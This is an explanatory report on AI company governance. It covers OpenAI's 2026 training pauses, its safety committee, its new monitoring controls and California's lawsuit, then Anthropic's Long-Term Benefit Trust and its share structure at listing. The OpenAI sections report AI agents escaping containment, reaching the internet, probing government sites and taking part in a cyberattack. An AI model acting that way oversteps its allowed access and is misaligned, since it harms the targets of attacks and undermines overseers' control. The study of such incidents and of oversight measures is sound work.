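OpenAI paused some of its work twice after the attack. In late July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards models for completing tasks successfully. OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the second pause, its largest planned training run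 remained on hold until August 28.

The second pause followed another escape on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to be working offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run and later "decided to pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI later gave the dates of the pause as September 20 to October 1. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts the decision to halt development on September 25, so some models may have continued training for several days after the escape.

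Management appears to have made both decisions. The August post uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the SSC nor the board. The September report also attributes the decision to "we", and Micah Carroll, of OpenAI's preparedness staff, publicly explained that the most capable models would stay switched off until the company had strengthened its systems. The SSC could have asked for either pause in private, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it often works informally. But the officials who had insisted on a strong committee were scrutinizing OpenAI, so the company would have had good reason to mention any role the committee played.

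OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the expanded monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said that whether it lasted would depend partly on market pressure, as The Next Web reported.

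These decisions show that OpenAI's management will sometimes give up time and money for safety, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do without public pressure. By August a coalition of state attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show it was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Continuing as before could have harmed the company more than pausing.

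Letting management decide when to end its own pause is also a problem. OpenAI resumed work in August after concluding that it had improved its safeguards, and another agent escaped within about five weeks of the announcement. In September it promised to resume only when it was "confident" in additional safeguards. The SSC could set the conditions for restarting and ask someone outside the research teams to check that they are met. That would be a substantial use of its authority even if management had ordered the pause.

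### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It confirmed the classification in *Path to Astra* on September 1, making Astra its first model at that level. With the right tools, such a model can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The Preparedness Framework did not yet specify what safeguards a Critical model needed, and OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that the company designated Astra as Critical and chose safeguards for it without making that update. The framework also calls for a review at least once a year, but in September it was 17 months old and still did not reflect the restructuring or the SSC's power to stop a release.

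OpenAI did act on its own threshold by imposing stricter security on Astra and keeping a significant number of training and testing jobs paused until they met the new requirements. But if a standard isn't written until the crisis, management can decide what counts as enough, and the committee has no existing rule to enforce. The SSC can demand more than the framework requires, but part-time directors can more easily insist on an existing rule than devise a new one while a major release is waiting.

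### The changes in the autumn

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, meaning a detailed, evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

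In November OpenAI also introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads, and then described its wider safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), frontier models now train without live internet access, and Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before its public release. OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

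The extra review addresses one of the weaknesses that the Hugging Face incident exposed, because the main decision no longer waits until just before release. The review would not by itself have caught the July attack, which happened during research. For that stage OpenAI relies on monitoring and automatic pauses. Under rules it announced in August, staff who receive an urgent alert should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Fortune (2026)). No committee of directors could respond that quickly, so it makes sense for staff to have this power. The SSC's job is to check that staff use it and that their managers do not discourage them.

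Management still runs most of these controls. If employees disagree about whether to disclose a safety incident, for example, the Safety Advisory Group settles the dispute. But in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their findings could give the SSC information that does not depend on the people it oversees.

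### Part-time directors and missing staff

All the SSC's members are part-time directors. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, to make grants and run its general operations, and still had no chief executive.

If the SSC lacked staff, that would be partly the Foundation's choice. The memorandum requires the PBC to give the Foundation reasonable services and resources for free, including access to employees, research and AI models. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore get its own analysts unless most of the Foundation's directors saw no need for them.

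Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see such a need. Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that the PBC does AI research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The PBC can reasonably employ the safety researchers, since they need to work closely with the models, but somebody working for the SSC should be able to check what they and their managers report.

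### Directors on both boards

When Not For Private Gain published its review, nine of the Foundation's ten directors (all except Kolter) still also sat on the PBC's board, so they could end up judging their own decisions. The nine included every director who was on the SSC with Kolter when he joined.

Having the same directors on both boards has some advantages. A director who attends PBC meetings hears about problems earlier, and the Foundation might struggle to supervise the company if its directors knew nothing about the business. But Kolter can get much of this information without a vote on the PBC board, because the restructuring agreements let him attend all PBC board and committee meetings. The same arrangement would work for other SSC members. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, worries that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by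 the potential for profits".

Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having other commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. OpenAI announced their appointments on July 21, the day it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

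Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's products wants better and cheaper models, but it has a lot to lose from a wave of cyberattacks, so its chief executive might well support a delay. A data center investor has a more direct interest in OpenAI's growth. Under the restructuring agreements, the PBC's own board decides whether a relationship compromises a director's independence.

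### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026, shortly after the review appeared, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. The Foundation said he would attend PBC board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers.

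Christiano is unusually critical of the AI industry for a board appointee. He has warned that AI development could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). He also has the technical knowledge to notice when a safety report leaves something out. Management would have had little reason to accept him if it wanted a committee that would approve everything.

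But Christiano does not solve the staffing problem, because he is one more part-time director. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The Foundation said that in this role he would recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which limits the conflict between his two jobs. If nobody else has joined or left since the review, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

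Christiano's appointment appears to meet OpenAI's late-October deadline for having a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. But the memorandum says that "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. On a strict reading, one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board. Adding Christiano still serves the clause's main purpose, although moving an existing director would have reduced the overlap between the two boards more.

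### Compliance after the first year

Not For Private Gain's review assessed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. Longstanding critics of the restructuring from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI wrote the review, but it did not find that OpenAI had clearly broken any of the commitments. It rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", generally because there was no public sign of a breach. The other seven raised doubts or were not yet due. Several ratings need updating.

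| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| PBC directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | California sued over the Hugging Face attack |
| The SSC can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant, based on Kolter's testimony | OpenAI said it had held back some models, without crediting the SSC |
| The PBC gives the Foundation the resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | Christiano joined the SSC as a director, not as staff |
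| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy this |
| Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Christiano has no vote on the PBC's board, so his arrival does not affect this |
| OpenAI meets regularly with the attorneys general | Presumed compliant | California accused OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations |
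| The PBC reports publicly on its mission every year | To be determined | Due around the end of October, but its publication is unconfirmed |

The annual report could answer many of the open questions about the SSC, but OpenAI had not published one by September 3, and it is unclear whether it has since. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date, so the first was due around October 28, a year after the restructuring closed. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain which decisions count as safety and security matters, when the SSC has used its authority, what resources it has, and when it learned of the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The memorandum requires the report to show progress toward the mission but does not specifically require these details.

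A coalition letter publicized by the Economic Security Project asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its adherence to the memorandum provided enough independent oversight.

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The state counts more than 80 escapes from containment (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The state has yet to prove these allegations.

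The suit is based on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the state can seek penalties and court-ordered safeguards without first proving a breach of the memorandum. Bonta named the Foundation as a defendant, treating it as more than a grantmaker. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand the SSC's records and question its members about what they knew before July 20.

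## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock listing

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a narrower role at Anthropic than the OpenAI Foundation has at OpenAI. It cannot stop the release of a model, and it has no financial stake in the company. Its main power is to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic announced its plan for this in 2023, but by October 2026 the Trust's appointees had made up a majority of the board for only about five weeks.

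### Why the founders wanted a trust

Anthropic planned for the Long-Term Benefit Trust almost from its founding. Its Series A funding documents from 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic asked lawyers to look for weaknesses in the design and spent a year searching for suitable members. The committee became the Trust in 2023, when Anthropic closed its Series C round and created a special class of stock for it.

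According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw that laws and norms did not yet restrain the companies developing it. They also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales. They therefore wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to acting responsibly while letting investors profit.

Anthropic meant the Trust for "extreme events" and did not expect it to interfere with ordinary business, where it thought the same decisions usually served both the mission and profit. For example, the Trust could make sure that Anthropic's leaders had a reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if doing so might let a competitor reach the market first.

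The trustees would not make such decisions themselves. If the board had to decide within days whether to release a dangerous model, the trustees' influence would depend mostly on whom they had chosen as directors months or years earlier.

### The special share and the trustees' powers

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its purpose matches the company's. Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI's directors must ignore profit in safety decisions, while Anthropic's trustees and directors never have to ignore it and could always put it first.

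The Trust elects directors through its Class T stock. In 2023 it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It was due to gain a second seat in May 2026 or once the company had raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027 or once the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first in each case. Anthropic reached the fundraising thresholds well before those dates, so the Trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November 2024. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven seats, four of them for the Trust.

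Anthropic gave two reasons for phasing in the Trust's power. Simple governance often works best for a young company, which needs more checks as it grows and has more effect on people outside it. A slow start also gave Anthropic time to correct mistakes in an arrangement it called an experiment.

The Trust has five seats for voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the Trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments but don't need their approval. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and serve one-year terms, so that their colleagues reconsider them each year. Short terms make it easier to replace a trustee who contributes little, but they also give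 management a yearly chance to express doubts about one who causes trouble.

Trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The right is valuable to trustees because they do not work at Anthropic, but they still have to know what to ask for.

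Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an account by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Fried and Reiter put the notice period at five days and stress that the Trust cannot veto these steps. The Trust can refuse consent only to changes that would undermine its right to elect directors, such as some changes to the size of the board.

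Suppose Anthropic tells the trustees on a Monday that it plans to transfer its best model to another company. They can try to persuade the directors they elected to vote against the plan. If those directors support it, the trustees can apparently remove them without giving a reason. But they would need replacements by the end of the week, and the Trust has taken months to fill a seat.

Until 2026, the Trust's directors also could not approve certain matters by themselves. Those matters needed the votes of 61% of Anthropic's directors or the consent of the director elected by its preferred stockholders, and the Trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board. An unpublished investors' rights agreement listed these matters, so outsiders could not tell how much the rule covered. A majority could still vote a proposal down, which is probably the power that matters most in a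 dispute over safety. According to loops, Anthropic dropped the rule from its certificate of incorporation in September 2026.

### Trustees and directors, 2023 to October 2026

| Date | Trustees | Board |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the first five: Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | The Trust's first director is due but does not arrive |
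| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | |
| May 2024 | | The Trust elects Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent |
| July 2024 | | The Trust gains the right to a second seat |
| November 2024 | | The Trust gains the right to a third seat, a majority of five |
| May 2025 | | The Trust elects Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | |
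| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson are no longer trustees | |
| February 2026 | | Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief, joins |
| April 2026 | | The Trust elects Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and its appointees become a majority |
| May 2026 | | Kreps leaves |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to work for Anthropic | |
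| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins, leaving one vacancy | Kreps's seat is still empty on October 7 |

Anthropic had promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board "within 4 years", or by 2027. It met that deadline a year early, announcing on April 14, 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority. But the Trust had been entitled to a majority since November 2024 and took 17 months to use the right. Its first director also joined the board about eight months late. The charter gave the trustees the right to fill the seats on time, so they were at least partly responsible for the delay. They may have had trouble finding suitable people, or may have been in no hurry because they were satisfied with the existing board.

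Sources also disagree about who made up the majority in April. Fried and Reiter list the Trust's four directors as Hastings, Kreps, Narasimhan and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. In October, loops instead placed Amodei in a seat elected by common stockholders and Liddell in one of the Trust's. It placed Liddell only by process of elimination, since Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment had not mentioned the Trust. This version fits the April announcement better, because if Amodei had held a Trust seat since 2024, the Trust would already have had three of the five directors when Hastings joined.

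The question matters because a senior executive is a poor check on management. All four of the Trust's directors on loops's list came from outside the company, but on Fried and Reiter's list, the Trust's board majority depended on counting one of the two people who run the company.

Kreps stepped down on May 22, probably because of a conflict of interest, and the Trust lost its majority on either list. Three of the six remaining directors held Trust seats. If the board split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust still had the right to fill the empty seat and restore its majority, but it had not done so more than four months later, as Anthropic prepared to list its stock.

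Vacancies on the Trust itself lasted even longer. It does not appear to have had all five trustees since December 2023. Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, the research organization he headed. Christiano left for a government post at the US AI Safety Institute and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but the ban on holding equity does not stop trustees from hoping for a well-paid job there. A waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for Anthropic would reduce this problem.

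### The override clause

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed. It called this a "failsafe" and said the required majorities would increase as the Trust gained power, but gave no percentages. Anthropic reasoned that such an unusual arrangement was unlikely to be right at the first attempt, so there had to be a way to correct it even if the trustees objected.

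Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on the blog AI Lab Watch, warned in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors could strip the Trust of its power, because the percentages of stockholder support required were not public. He then obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Stockholders could meet the requirement in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

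| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One combined vote | 75% of the voting power | 85% of the voting power |
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

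Non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own stock did not count. Changing the Trust's rights in the certificate also required approval from at least 75% of the board. On a five-member board, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three in Trust seats.

This apparently strong protection applied to the certificate, but the trustees' own rules are in a separate trust agreement. Stockholders who could rewrite that agreement might not need to amend the certificate or ask the board. Morley and colleagues wrote that the certificate, the trust agreement and the other main contracts all used the same amendment procedures, which suggests that the same percentages applied to all of them. Stein-Perlman could not confirm this, and also found a clause in the certificate that seemed to prevent Anthropic from weakening the Trust's stock at all while the Trust held it.

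According to loops, the September 2026 certificate contained no way for other stockholders to override the Trust. It allowed the Trust's stock to be converted into ordinary common stock only with the Trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement.

The trust agreement remained secret for three years, as did a voting agreement to which the Trust was apparently a party. The voting agreement, loops noted, might restrict the Trust's choice of directors. On October 22, 2026, when Anthropic was courting stock market investors, a *Wall Street Journal* report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. Four days later, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), Anthropic filed for its listing and made the trust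 agreement public as one of 33 exhibits.

Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic kept the agreement private because its terms would look bad. Secrecy is weak evidence of that, since private companies rarely publish their agreements with investors. But Anthropic was using the Trust to persuade the public that it could be trusted, while asking people to take the most important terms on faith. As an easy compromise, Stein-Perlman had proposed that Anthropic let a trusted outsider read the agreement in confidence and say publicly whether it raised serious concerns. Stein-Perlman also asked Anthropic to promise to announce any major change to the Trust. Otherwise, the trustees could have lost some of their powers without the public knowing.

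### A hypothetical vote

The effect of the override clause depends on the threshold and on who can vote. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and an early worry was that together they might control enough shares to dominate an override vote. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said in 2024 that neither company owned voting shares and that their holdings would not count toward the supermajority.

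In a hypothetical example, Anthropic has 1,000 shares. Its seven founders own 130, which is close to the combined stake of about 13% implied by Fried and Reiter's figures for early 2026. Amazon and Google own 300 nonvoting shares. Other investors and employees own the remaining 570, all of which carry votes. The directors in Trust seats have delayed a profitable model, and every shareholder except the founders wants to remove the trustees.

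The rebels have 570 of the 700 votes. They win under the 75% threshold, which requires 525, but fall 25 short under the 85% threshold, which requires 595. If Amazon and Google could also vote, the rebels would have 870 of 1,000 votes, or 87%, and would win under either threshold.

In this example, the founders can protect the Trust from all the other stockholders, but only because the threshold is high and Amazon and Google have no votes. The separate votes don't help the other stockholders either, because most of the founders would have to agree. If the founders want to end the arrangement, however, they need only 465 of the other 570 votes to reach 85%. The owners of less than 60% of the company could then end it, and Amazon and Google could not prevent this. The Trust is therefore much better protected from outside investors than from the founders, who also keep a large role in any override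 after the listing.

The voting balance can change without anyone amending a document. New funding rounds dilute the founders' stake. Under the share terms in Anthropic's October 2026 filing, non-voting shares generally gain votes when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon and Google sold all 300 shares in the example to pension funds, the rebels could win again.

Amazon and Google also have influence that does not depend on votes. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which would make a long delay to a model more expensive. A trustee might worry about that money well before an override.

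### Whether the threat of removal makes trustees reasonable

Stein-Perlman's argument holds even if stockholders never vote. If trustees expect to be removed for making a costly decision, they may avoid making it. The Trust would then appear from the outside to be working smoothly, even though it could never do anything that a large majority of stockholders strongly disliked.

Fried and Reiter expect the same deterrent effect but mostly welcome it. They think it makes trustees less likely to harm both investors and the mission, as they believe the boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI did, though they accept that it also makes trustees more likely to do too little. They expect stockholders to use this power only when the trustees seem plainly unreasonable, not when humanity is actually in danger. In that situation, they think most investors would not oppose the trustees, and those who did would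 fear public criticism or government intervention.

The disagreement is about whether stockholders can recognize an unreasonable decision. They probably can in extreme cases. Few people would defend trustees who tried to close Anthropic because of a rumor. And if a model had already helped someone attack a power grid, few investors would want to be seen dismissing the trustees who had tried to stop it.

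The earlier example is harder, because the model might earn $1 billion in three months and qualified researchers disagree about whether it is dangerous. The directors have seen the test results, but stockholders see only a delay and a falling valuation. The directors cannot fully explain their decision because publishing the evidence might help attackers. A large majority of stockholders could sincerely conclude that the directors were being unreasonable. Stein-Perlman's concern seems stronger here, because the Trust exists partly for decisions where the danger is not yet obvious to everyone.

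A high threshold makes this less likely because it lets a cautious minority protect the trustees. In the comments under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman came to partly accept this view, tentatively calling the threshold "super reasonable" after learning more about who held Anthropic's stock. Stein-Perlman had also worried that stockholders could control the trustees through their right to enforce the trust agreement, but someone independent of Anthropic said that such a right was normal in Delaware and mattered only if trustees broke the rules. Stein-Perlman had not verified this and still wanted to see the agreement.

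Anthropic's history so far does little to settle the argument. Besides the override clause, Fried and Reiter list other possible reasons why the company has had no public breakdown like OpenAI's, including its youth, the people involved and the limited power of the Trust's directors. The last reason deserves a lot of weight because, until April 2026, directors appointed by the Trust could not have outvoted the rest of the board and so had little opportunity to provoke a confrontation.

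### Governance experience and AI safety experience

In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic described the Trust as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The first five trustees broadly matched that description. Christiano was a leading AI safety researcher, and Matheny ran a research organization that works on national security. Bahl and Shah led global health and development charities, and Robinson ran the American arm of a charity group.

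Christiano and Matheny had both left the Trust by April 2024. Stein-Perlman regarded them as its two AI safety experts and worried that the remaining trustees would not replace them with people of similar experience. They had not done so by October 2026. The four trustees then were Shah; Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Most of the outside directors had run large companies. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, had left the board when Kreps joined it. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

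When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) said it chooses trustees for their knowledge "across a wide range of areas". Daniela Amodei said Bernanke would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field, and Shah pointed to Stubbs's experience running large scientific projects that involved universities, government and national laboratories.

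There is a reasonable case for each appointment. Bernanke managed a financial crisis in which experts had badly underestimated the danger. He has also endorsed a book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, so he must know about the most extreme concerns. Stubbs advises the US government on defense technology and knows how to question a technical result. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which requires good judgment about people more than a background in machine learning. Trustees and directors can also consult Anthropic's many safety researchers.

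It is a weaker defense of the group as a whole. The researchers work for the managers the board oversees, so if a safety report leaves out an awkward result, somebody outside management needs to notice. Two members of OpenAI's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Christiano, could plausibly do that. In October 2026, none of Anthropic's trustees had made a career in AI safety, and neither had any of the outside directors the Trust had elected. The trustees could use their right to company resources to hire independent technical advisers, but Fried and Reiter understand that the Trust receives only modest funding for its expenses.

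The trustees wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, and they could use that commentary to disagree openly with management. In October they still had one trustee to choose and Kreps's successor to elect, so they could have added a safety specialist to both the trust and the board without removing anybody.

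## Who controls Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Buyers got a claim on the company's profits but very little power over it. The seven co-founders control general shareholder votes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and Anthropic's employees can make the final decision in some disputes over the Trust's choices.

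Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite their weak voting rights. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, reports that they paid $83 a share for 980 million shares, above the proposed range of $70 to $78. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of these for net proceeds of $78.8 billion, and raised another $26 billion in a private sale at the same time. Before the listing, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' new powers, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

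### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's October 2026 filing describes five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains when the founders' share lapses. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the technology news site TechCrunch, gives more details on how the special classes end.

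| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Full | No end date, and no conversion into another class |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | Unclear |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days, or by the founders' choice from ten years after the listing |
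| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with no general vote | None | No end date, but 85% of common shareholders can vote to end the Trust, or the Trust can withdraw with the board's approval |

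Anthropic has also set aside roughly 5% of its stock, almost 847 million Class N shares, for a Public Benefit Fund it created. The fund can give money to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways, according to Bilanz. Its shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. They carry no votes, so the fund cannot influence the company as a shareholder.

### The arithmetic of the founders' vote

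Suppose the Class A shares carry 1,000 votes, which is 49.9% of the general vote. The Class F share then carries the other 1,004 or so, and the founders win by about four votes even if every Class A holder opposes them. If Anthropic issues another 1,000 Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 2,008, so the founders keep their majority however much stock Anthropic sells.

The founders' real margin is larger because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. If the Public Benefit Fund's shares are 5% of the company, there are about 17 billion shares in total, and the founders own roughly a tenth of them. They would then hold at least about 100 of the 1,000 Class A votes in the example. If they vote together, they would outvote everyone else by about 1,104 to 900.

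The founders can keep this power even if they give away most of their Anthropic stock. Each has promised to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away up to 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would control 50.1% of the vote while owning about 0.2% of the company.

Founders who give away stock have less to lose from delaying a profitable model, which could help the mission. But even 0.2% of Anthropic was worth almost $3 billion at the offer price. The founders would also be voting while bearing little of the financial damage that a bad decision did to other shareholders.

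### How the founders decide

A company called the Founder LLC owns the Class F share. The LLC's first members are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. A majority of the remaining members decides how to vote the share, so any four can decide while all seven are members.

If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the Class A majority decides. Suppose six founders remain and divide three to three over a proposal that Class A holders support by 600 votes to 400. The Class F share then adds about 602 votes in favor and 402 against, and the proposal passes. As 凤凰网 points out, ordinary shareholders could have more say than they expected if the founders fall out.

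As founders leave, their power also becomes concentrated in those who remain. If only three remain, two people can control most of the votes in a company that investors valued at around $1.5 trillion. If another founder leaves and none returns within 90 days, the Class F share disappears.

Public shareholders would then control the general vote, but they could not quickly replace the board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says the directors would be split into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers. The Trust would still elect most of the directors, so a buyer could not gain control of the board through share purchases alone, even by waiting for those terms to end.

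### Seven board seats

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders control the general vote that elects the other three. When Anthropic filed for its listing, those three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital.

Outside investors lost their dedicated board seat when Anthropic listed. Before then, holders of voting preferred stock elected Razavi to that seat, according to loops. Razavi can still speak for outside investors, but the founders can now choose someone else.

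One of the Trust's four seats was still empty in late October. With seven directors, the Trust's four can outvote the other three if they vote together. With six, the two groups have three votes each and a proposal needs four under Delaware's ordinary rule, so either group can block a proposal but needs a vote from the other to pass one.

Before the listing, Dario Amodei had a casting vote as chief executive, which let him break ties in management's favor. It is unclear whether he still has it, because loops expected the company to amend its certificate of incorporation again just before the shares began trading, and neither KSL nor 凤凰网 mentions a casting vote when describing the new structure. If he does, he could use it to pass a tied proposal that the Trust's three directors opposed. Otherwise, the proposal would fail.

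### When employees can decide

Anthropic's structure also includes a check on the Trust. According to 凤凰网, one of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the Trust nominates that director, or removes them without cause (without alleging misconduct), the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

On this account, the check is narrow. The Trust can fill its other three seats and remove those directors without asking employees. It can also remove the designated director for misconduct. Employees have no such vote over the three directors whom the founders effectively choose. 凤凰网 does not explain who designates the director, whether the designation stays with one seat, or how large a majority of employees must agree. Employees presumably vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic's filing limits to "certain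 limited matters".

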